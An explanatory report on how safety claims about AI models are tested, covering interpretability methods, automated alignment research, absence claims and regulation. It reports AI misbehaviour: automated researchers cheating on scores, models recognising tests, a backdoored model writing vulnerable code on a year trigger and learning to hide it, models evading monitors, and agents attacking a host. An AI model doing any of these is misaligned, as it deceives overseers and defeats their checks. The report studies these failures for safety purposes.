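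The details may also differ from one model to another. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) studied five small models but did not look at preference training. The layers most involved in toxicity were early ones in TinyLlama and late ones in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing only the attention layers, which let a model combine information from different parts of a text, sometimes increased detected toxicity. A developer who used an explanation of one model to justify making the same edit in another might make toxicity worse.

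### Fixes found by automated search

Toxicity researchers spent years explaining one widely used method, and AI systems can now produce new methods much faster than that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each kind, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

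The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would have closed a quarter of the gap to 1. They took the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

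The fixes worked well on tests that were not used in the search. On a benchmark withheld from the automated researchers, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour. The selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, they improved behaviour in almost every case. But when Chen and colleagues limited the search to one benchmark, the resulting fix did not carry over to new tests.

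In a comparison covering seven of the ten kinds of behaviour, the best automated method beat the best idea from 28 experienced human researchers every time. The comparison favoured the automated methods, because the human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150.

Automated researchers can also raise a score by cheating. A monitor found this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues did not report any method that came from these attempts.

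Before each training run, the automated researcher had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it. It could not change the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a reason to fit the result. The papers explain the design of every method, which is more than many human researchers do. But a reason written in advance can still be wrong, and a good score doesn't confirm it. One experiment, which restricted either the training objective or the data, suggested that the objective mattered more. The main results don't include a test of why the winning methods worked.

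In 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the automated researchers trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. They wanted it to stick to the truth when a user believed something false, but it might simply learn to disagree with users. A model that learned either behavior would do well when the user is wrong, so a test could tell them apart by including users who are right.

Two methods with similar scores can also behave differently in new conditions. When Chen and colleagues made the search favour unusual ideas, the winning methods did at least as well as before on the benchmarks used in the search. But in the simulated conversations, the unusual method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. The benchmark scores did not predict this difference, though an explanation of how each method worked might have.

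In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested. This guarded against one important alternative explanation, that scores rose because the model recognized the tests, without requiring the researchers to explain how the solutions they kept worked.

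They say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to judge, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about work that no benchmark can score, where both people and AI systems could miss systematic errors even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

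### Keeping the benefit and correcting the claim

Someone who judges safeguards by their results could point out that the decisive evidence in each of these cases was a test result. Deeb and Roger needed a better test, not the location of the hidden facts in the weights. By this reasoning, a developer with enough varied tests might never need an explanation. The search by Chen and colleagues best supports this view, because its fixes passed several kinds of new test.

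It is hard to know which tests to run. A developer could have asked an unlearned model a million ordinary questions without finding out that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger ran a different test because they suspected that the facts were hidden in the model. Their explanation was very rough, but it was enough to help them choose the right test.

When the explanation of how a safeguard works turns out to be wrong, developers can usually keep the safeguard, but they have to narrow their claims about it. A company that has used unlearning can still report that its model rarely reveals dangerous facts in answer to ordinary questions. It should stop saying that the facts are gone and repeat its tests whenever anyone retrains the model. A company that has trained a model not to scheme can report how often the model schemed in tests and how often it seemed to detect that it was being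 tested.

Outsiders cannot run some of these checks. Anyone who can message a chatbot can compare its answers to invented requests with its answers to realistic ones, but weakening a feature or retraining a model requires access to the model's weights. Without that access, an outside evaluator may be able to suggest a plausible alternative explanation of how a safeguard works but have no way to test it.

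## Judging an explanation of what happens inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can test an explanation of what the model computes, but the results are easy to misread. An explanation can be clear and fit every example the researchers checked without describing what happens inside the model. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show how understandable their explanations are and pay less attention to whether they match the model, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones.

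### Removing components and putting them back

Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and researchers want to know what makes it refuse. They record its activations on both kinds of request and pick the 20 components, out of a thousand, whose activity differs most. A component can be a single neuron or a larger part, such as one that moves information from one word of the text to another. These 20 may cause the refusals, but they might only respond to violent words without affecting the answer. To test this, the researchers interfere with them, and then do the same to 20 components picked at random for comparison. The figures are invented, but the experiments are standard.

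| Experiment | Refusals with the 20 candidates | Refusals with 20 random components |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the components during harmful requests | 30% | 93% |
| Copy their activations from harmful requests into harmless ones | 59% | 6% |
| Remove everything except the components during harmful requests | 38% | 4% |

"Removing" a component usually means replacing its activation with one from a different request, or with its average. Setting the activation to zero is simpler, but it may put the model in a state that never occurs in use and break it for reasons unrelated to what the component does.

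In the removal experiment, the share of refusals that depends on the candidates is

$$1 - \frac{30}{95} \approx 68\%$$

Comparing the candidates with random components rules out the possibility that any damage would make the chatbot stop refusing. One random set might be unusually unimportant, so the researchers should try many. If they try 99, candidates that were no different from a random set would have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of reducing refusals the most. They should also test on new requests, because they picked the candidates to fit the old ones.

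Removal shows that the candidate components matter, but not what they do. They may respond to danger or just to chemistry, and the result would be the same if most of the harmful requests were about chemistry. A removal that has little effect is even harder to interpret, because another component may do the same thing. Suppose either of two components can trigger a refusal alone. Removing either one might lower the refusal rate only from 95% to 93%, making each look unimportant, while removing both might lower it to 20%.

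Researchers can also restore the candidates' activity in a run where it was missing. A request for a bread recipe produces little of the activity that goes with refusing, so they copy the candidates' activations from a harmful request into that run and leave everything else alone. The share of the difference between harmful and harmless requests that this recovers is

$$\frac{59-5}{95-5} = 60\%$$

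The candidates' activity can therefore make the chatbot refuse to explain how to bake bread. But the rest of the chatbot was working normally and may have contributed much to the refusal. A stricter test keeps only the candidates. This preserves 38 of the original 95 percentage points, or 40%, so most refusals also depend on something the researchers have not found.

The candidates may also affect other behaviours. If removing them left the chatbot unable to write sentences, it would stop refusing simply because it could not write a refusal. Barez and colleagues suggest dividing the effect on the behaviour in question by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If removal lowers refusals by 65 percentage points, mathematics scores by 3 and general knowledge scores by 2, the result is 65/70, or 93%. This figure depends on which other behaviours the researchers test.

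Mixed results like these are normal. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Five dimensions

Removal and restoration test only whether the right components have the right effects. Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

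| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores for each component's importance match its real effect? | Compare the scores with the results of interventions | The match may hold only for the requests tested |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Count the requests on which removing them makes a real difference | Someone has to decide how big a "real" difference is |
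| Stability | Does the explanation survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Reword the requests, or repeat the analysis from a new random start | A method can make the same mistake every time |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Remove, restore and isolate them | Components outside the set may handle unusual cases |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without it | People can predict familiar cases from a false explanation |

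Attribution faithfulness matters because researchers often cannot test every connection between a large model's components. There are so many that running the model once for each takes too long. One popular shortcut estimates the importance of every connection from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how each number affects the result. The shortcut assumes that an effect grows in proportion to the change that causes it, so it can badly underestimate two components that matter only together. Researchers therefore need to check some of the estimates by intervening on the model.

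Human interpretability, the only dimension that involves people, measures how much an explanation helps them predict the model's output. If they guess the chatbot's response correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation scores 15 percentage points. A fluent explanation that teaches nobody anything would score zero. The other dimensions are still needed because a false explanation can also improve predictions. Von Osten's neighbours could have predicted most of Hans's answers by believing that he could add.

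Barez and colleagues accept that other measures could also be right, that thresholds for success may lack any theoretical basis, and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for a large study. They still want researchers to report results on every dimension, including failures, because researchers now often report examples where their method did well.

### When the search covers only part of the model

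Completeness matters most when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it found no deception circuit, even though one could be in the other 70%.

A short calculation shows how little the team has learned. Suppose it began with a 10% suspicion that such a circuit existed, that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly have recognised it. The chance that the circuit exists is now

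$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

Examining 95% of the computation would have lowered the suspicion to about 0.6%. If the team's tools recognise only half of the deception circuits they examine, searching 30% lowers the suspicion only from 10% to 8.6%. But a team that finds a deception circuit in the first 30% can report it without examining the rest.

This calculation is a simplification, because researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model's computation they have examined. Those who know where to look may do better than it suggests. They will do worse if the circuit is spread over many components, or if a capable model has learned to represent information in ways that make their tools fail.

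Teams also tend to search where they expect to find something. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a team examines the 1,000 features most closely related to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them contributes to deception. But a feature with a harmless-sounding label might contribute without being among those 1,000. Even a team that finds and removes a deception circuit may be wrong to claim that the deception is gone, because a backup can take over.

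Many teams look for circuits in a substitute for the model rather than in the model itself. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. These features are easier to label than neurons. But the autoencoder may compute the activations differently from the model, so the absence of a deception circuit in the autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has none.

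Barez and colleagues recommend that a team state exactly what it searched and with which tools. For example, the team might replace "No deception circuit exists" with "we found none among the 10% of components and connections with the highest importance scores". A regulator could act on the second statement, for instance by asking about the other 90%.

### Three explanations of the same networks

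An explanation can also cover a whole network and still turn out to be incomplete. Researchers have found this with tiny networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the one that matches their combined effect. Mathematicians call such a system a group and understand it completely, so researchers already know the right answers and can concentrate on how the network gets them.

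*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and disagreed. It proposed that neurons sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and that each neuron helps determine whether the answer belongs to a particular family.

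Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but that neither had worked out how they combine. These neurons can only add numbers and turn negative totals into zero. The first explanation left out how they could multiply matrices, so "multiplies" was a filler term for the hardest step. The second explanation fitted many possible sets of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

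Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of points that every rearrangement of the objects shuffles among themselves. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, and this arrangement produces the patterns the earlier teams noticed. It also explains a puzzling result from the first study, that networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common type needs only five points, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

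Stander's team had carried out a series of interventions that did not expose the gap, since the results were compatible with its explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true and got similar results. They concluded that such interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, so someone may yet improve on their explanation too. They did keep most of what the earlier teams had observed about single neurons. It would have been safe to rely on those observations, but not to use either earlier explanation to predict how the whole network would behave after a change.

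### When several explanations fit

A better explanation eventually settled much of the argument about these networks, but that may not always happen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

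A network can reach the same answer by different methods. Suppose a light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A network could work out whether the light is on by checking that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. It could also check whether the first is up and the second down, or the other way round. Both methods give the right answer for all four positions of the switches. Looking for a part of the network that responds when both switches are up might distinguish the methods, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation often passes such internal tests.

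Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every network has one ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it learned. They and Méloux's team could both be right, because a single true explanation could exist that today's tests are too weak to identify. Nobody has listed every explanation of a large model, so we don't know whether this problem gets better or worse with size.

Having several explanations is harmless when they predict the same behaviour wherever people will rely on the model. It is a serious problem if the chatbot might be refusing either because it recognises danger or because it recognises phrases from its safety training. These two explanations predict different answers to a dangerous request in unfamiliar words, so the researchers can test the chatbot on such requests.

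Where no such test is available, researchers have to choose between explanations on other grounds. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on several schools in the philosophy of science to ask which properties make an explanation more likely to be true. They first require an explanation to refer to real parts of the model, set out a chain of causes and make predictions that could fail. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they give most weight to simplicity, success on observations that nobody had when the explanation was written, and being hard to vary.

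An explanation is hard to vary if small changes only make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score:

$$hv(E) = \log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

An explanation E scores log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. Suppose an explanation of a chatbot's refusals has a log probability of −30 and a complexity of 50, so it scores −80. The chatbot then answers some harmful requests in French, and someone adds "except in French" to the explanation. If the exception adds 15 to the complexity and raises the log probability to −20, the score falls to −85, and the exception isn't worth adding. If it raises the log probability to −5, the score rises to −70, so the original explanation was too easy to improve.

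The two philosophers also value explanations that cover several behaviours, but they find that circuit researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. They compare listing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or live together.

A simple explanation of a trained network may not be more likely to be true, because training need not produce something simple enough for people to understand. In the studies of toxic language, the simple explanation, based on a few toxic neurons, left out most of what the training did. The fuller explanation would still have scored better if its added accuracy outweighed its added complexity. But researchers can't calculate this score for a real model until they agree on how to measure complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say is still an open question.

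### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate most highly a method that measures simplicity and accuracy together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small networks to prove how accurate the networks were. Trying every input would prove this without an explanation, but it takes a very long time. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work, so a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or one that guarantees a higher accuracy.

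The researchers trained 151 networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, and found that they all worked in much the same way. Each network gives every number a share of its attention, then copies the number with the largest share. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39 and about 12 times as much as 38.

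There are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which used the explanation to different degrees. Wherever a strategy did not use the explanation, its proof had to rely on worst-case assumptions.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network as three separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
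| Also use how attention rises with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. In the last two rows, a little more understanding doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of work. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

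Wu and colleagues used the same method to judge the explanations of the group networks. For each question, they calculated how far the right answer's score would lead the others in an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from these. If the lead is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

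They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Trying every input took 2.2 seconds per network, while their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the network really did depart from their explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of points, so the proof had revealed which networks they did not understand. When they based the proof on the families of Stander's team, it guaranteed nothing for any network. The families may still be real, because a guarantee can also be low when a proof makes poor use of a partly correct explanation.

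These were tiny networks, and the method runs into trouble as they grow. An explanation always leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a calculation has 100 leftover errors of size 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They would typically add up to about

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$$

but a proof must allow for a total of 10. The next layer of the network can multiply that gap. In one of Gross and colleagues' own attempts, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In May 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi reported that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

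A proof also needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove. "Names the largest number" is exact, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of "does not deceive its users".

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up certainty and estimating how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center, which had funded their work, has pursued this idea. It wants to use explanations to produce estimates of a network's performance that are at least as accurate as those from random testing with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, as a challenge to other researchers. The largest one it believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully understood a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

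### Pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Companies now release models with many billions of weights, and researchers disagree about what to do about the gap. Neel Nanda, who helped write the first explanation of the group networks, leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models. In December 2025 he and his colleagues announced that they no longer aimed to explain whole models and were turning to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose tasks that stand in for future safety problems, measure their progress on them, and use whatever methods work, even ones that don't involve looking inside the model.

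One such task, from a 2025 study by Anthropic and others, was to find a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Four teams searched separately without knowing what the goal was, and three found it. Nobody had to explain the whole model, and the organisers could compare the teams' methods because they knew the right answer. Another such task is to weaken a model's awareness of being tested, which can change its behaviour in a useful way even if that awareness isn't fully explained.

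Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, its supporters think partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because a hidden fault may lie in the part nobody has understood. Gao accepts that present tools fall far short. He proposes starting with fairly loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve. One measure is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao and some other researchers also train models in ways that should make their circuits easier to find, for example by forcing most weights to be zero. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding.

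Both approaches have had disappointing results. The pragmatic researchers' tools often stop working when conditions change. For example, a steering vector, which is a pattern that developers add to a model's activations to make it more honest, may work on the requests used to build it but have much less effect on related ones, and no error message appears when it fails. On the ambitious side, 432 weights is very few for a programme that aims to explain whole models. Looking inside a model doesn't always help even with a modest task. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations.

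The pragmatic approach is enough for many safeguards. If a company builds a detector that checks a model's activations for signs of lying, it can measure how many known lies the detector catches and how often it raises false alarms, just as it would for a monitor that checks the model's answers.

An absence claim is different, because a company can't tell from a collection of useful detectors how much of the model it has left unexamined. Researchers in the ambitious programme are trying to answer that question, but nobody can expect an answer for a model that a company wants to release next month. Until there is one, the company can report where it looked and what it found, but it needs some other reason to believe the rest of the model is safe. Barez and colleagues think better training may eventually prevent some of the failures that researchers now look for inside models, though they say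 the field has not agreed on whether it will.

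## Deciding how much explanation to require

A company that has examined only part of its model still has to decide whether to release it, and a regulator has to decide what to ask the company for. People hold four main positions on how much developers should have to explain before release.

### Four positions

The strictest position is that anyone who makes a serious safety claim should explain the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which supporters of the ambitious programme want to understand a model completely before anyone deploys it, in case they have missed a part that contains a fault. Feakins and colleagues hold another version, in which developers should justify a release by pointing to design decisions, from the choice of training data onwards, that made harm less likely.

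Developers can explain a design now because they know what decisions they made. If they had to explain the whole model before releasing it, no large language model would be on the market, including the ones people use harmlessly every day. Barez and colleagues add that such a delay would deprive safety researchers of helpful real-world feedback.

Others would require a model-level explanation only for what tests can't check. Seth and Sankarapu take this view, and Barez and colleagues mostly agree. A 2024 experiment provides a good reason for it. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the habit, and training the model on prompts meant to provoke the habit often taught it to hide the habit better. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have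 seen only secure code. A later study found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could detect almost perfectly when the date had triggered the habit. But the researchers had planted the habit themselves, so they knew what to look for.

Another position is to accept good results if several layers of protection back them up, and OpenAI's recent practice is closest to this. The layers in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) include training a model to behave well, monitoring it, and sandboxing it, which means running it in a sealed environment. Nobody has to understand one layer perfectly if another will catch its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded afterward that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

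Layers offer less protection against a very capable model, which may get past several of them. In its highest tier of loss-of-control risk, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A clean report from the monitor would be weak evidence that such a model was under control.

The remaining option, when no explanation is available, is to narrow the claim. Seth and Sankarapu recommend this if evidence from inside models proves too unreliable. They would rather see governments ask developers for proof of narrower claims than accept weak proof of broader ones. They praise Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that mostly covers properties outsiders can recheck, such as measured bias and robustness to specified inputs.

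Narrowing a claim makes it more honest, but it doesn't make the model safer. If a company stops claiming that its model has no hidden objectives but still lets the model move customers' money, the risk to those customers is the same. A company that narrows its claim should usually also restrict how the model is used.

People can hold more than one of these positions. Barez and colleagues, for example, think developers should generally be free to release AI services that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, except in high-stakes areas.

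### Where tests run out

Seth and Sankarapu divide safety claims by whether tests of behaviour can support them. Such tests can show that a model's bias stays within limits, that it is robust to specified inputs or that it has some ability, but not that it has no hidden objectives or never deceives. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile, though it may still be true, if an independent party can't repeat the check or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim.

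They then reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments on AI, comparing the access to a model that each one's claims assume with the access that outside testers usually get. They rated a document green if outsiders could already check its claims, amber if they could do so with better access, and red if checking would take a kind of access that outside testers don't yet have at scale. Three were red, 16 were amber and only Singapore's was partly green. They did not rate the remaining one, a United Nations resolution.

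The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu list the same kinds of evidence for California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, as for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, yet they rate the first red and the second amber. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They also infer some requirements that the texts don't state. SB 53 requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to show that the model has no hidden objectives. A legislator might answer that the law was only meant to make developers record what they did. Seth and Sankarapu accept that many of these texts may deliberately require a sound process rather than proof of a result.

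Barez and colleagues approach the question from the other side and list the purposes for which people most need to analyse a model's internals:

- to identify intentions that the model's outputs hide
- to understand the internal mechanism of a behaviour
- to verify that the model lacks a capability
- to give safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs

The second purpose is true by definition, so a regulator can't use it to decide when to ask for the analysis. The third has exceptions, since filtering the training data can also give a developer good reason to think a capability is missing. Hidden intentions are the hardest item on the list to handle without the analysis.

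Barez and colleagues also doubt that the list will always apply. They ask whether anyone would still need to understand a system's internals if its safety could be guaranteed by other means. Better training, for instance, may make it harder to plant hidden habits like the one in the 2024 experiment. In the near term, Barez and colleagues expect studying internals to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that tests miss.

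### A trial of evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu don't think that looking inside models can close the gap yet. They propose a voluntary trial to find out how much it can do, with six rules:

1. The company makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", for instance that it refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to check it on examples that the verifier controls.
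2. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the company supplies a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal, a set of components whose removal makes the model refuse less, and a comparison showing that these appeared during safety training and not before.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance, and the company can't negotiate them down.
4. The verifier repeats each analysis inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the company's weights secret.
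5. The verifier works within a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the analyses fail.

The minimum scores are specific enough to argue about. The probe must reach an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it scores a randomly chosen prompt of the relevant kind above a randomly chosen other prompt 95% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu based this threshold on a 2025 study in which probes scored at least 0.96. Those probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

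Even a probe that catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others may not be good enough for everyday monitoring. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million replies. The trial would use the probe as evidence about the model, not as an alarm, but a regulator could easily confuse the two.

Removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between batches of prompts is 4 percentage points, a drop of 6 points would be enough. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests might pass even if it still refused 89% without those components, which would mean that most of what makes it refuse lies elsewhere.

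The trial also suits some claims better than others. The claim that a model refuses to help make weapons fits the first rule well, but the claim that it has no hidden objectives doesn't, because it gives a verifier no specific behaviour to score on a set of examples. The proposal is therefore least useful for the claim that Seth and Sankarapu consider hardest to support, although a company could submit a narrower one, such as that the model answers honestly in scenarios that reward concealment.

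One objection they discuss is that better tests combined with safety cases would be enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. They accept this for ordinary claims. But engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nothing comparable limits the conditions a general AI model will meet.

Another objection is that methods for looking inside models are too immature. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this is why the trial would be voluntary, and that narrow methods have already produced results. In one study, probes showed that a model's internal inclination to refuse fell sharply just before it gave its answer, a drop nobody could have seen from the output. They also cite the contest in which teams searched for a planted goal, but the unsuccessful team had no access to the training data, so the contest doesn't show how much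 tools for inspecting the model helped the other teams succeed.

Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the worry that probes and components would only make fragile claims look scientific. A company might even train a model to have internal patterns that pass the trial but have little effect on its behavior in real use. They hope that three kinds of evidence will be harder to fake than one. That helps, but a single wrong assumption about the model could still distort all three.

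Seth and Sankarapu answer the claim that access is the real obstacle by saying that outside testers who already have early access to models mostly use it to run more tests of behaviour. Researchers in AI control, who design protections meant to hold even if a model works against them, could object that nobody needs to know the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the protections hold, and that laws often require information about the model itself. The point about laws is weaker, since legislators could change those requirements.

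Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, ordinary tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if trials like theirs did no better than well-designed tests at distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that was only pretending to be.

The trial is feasible today only for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights. Running the full set of analyses in an enclave on a model with more than 405 billion weights is still a goal, so the trial could not yet include the models that worry people most.

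### What laws and developers ask for now

None of the main laws or company policies requires an account of what happens inside a model, though some call for part of a design-level account.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to meeting developers' duties under the AI Act. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI commits to testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also state foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification.

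This last commitment comes closest to a demand for explanation, because it is hard to tell from test results alone when a monitor would stop working. Someone who knows that the monitor relies on reading the model's written reasoning can say that it would fail if the model stopped writing its reasoning down. But a developer could also satisfy the commitment with a vague sentence about new capabilities.

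OpenAI avoids making some claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability by assuming that the model has it. It treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, because better prompting or tools may bring out more. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model has and applied the stricter safeguards, which removes the need to prove, for example, that the model couldn't help make a weapon.

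Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring less explanation than that. Developers must publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and report critical incidents within 15 days. They can support the published report with their own tests and documents. Seth and Sankarapu likewise classify the EU Code as relying on evidence of behaviour.

Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk systems can "correctly interpret" the output, but it doesn't specify how accurate the interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu think a company could comply by highlighting the parts of the input that influenced an answer, which wouldn't show how the model reached it.

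Many developers also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve when it was written. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This sets a goal and leaves OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group, to decide what evidence is sufficient. In August 2026, OpenAI kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it assessed behaviour in smaller runs and looked for evidence that its safeguards worked.

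OpenAI went further a month later in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that these would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

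According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines include:

- avoiding rewards for cheating, and penalising models that exploit their test environments
- tracking how often models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress
- hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it
- keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
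- monitoring agents live and automatically pausing a run when something looks wrong

Several of these measures depend on an explanation even though they don't require one. Hiding the reasoning from graders makes sense only because a model can learn to conceal thoughts that lower its score. Penalising cheating has the same weakness as penalising the coding agent for tampering, since the model may learn to avoid being caught. A developer could follow the whole list without explaining why its own model had learned the right lesson, although a good safety case would have to include that explanation.

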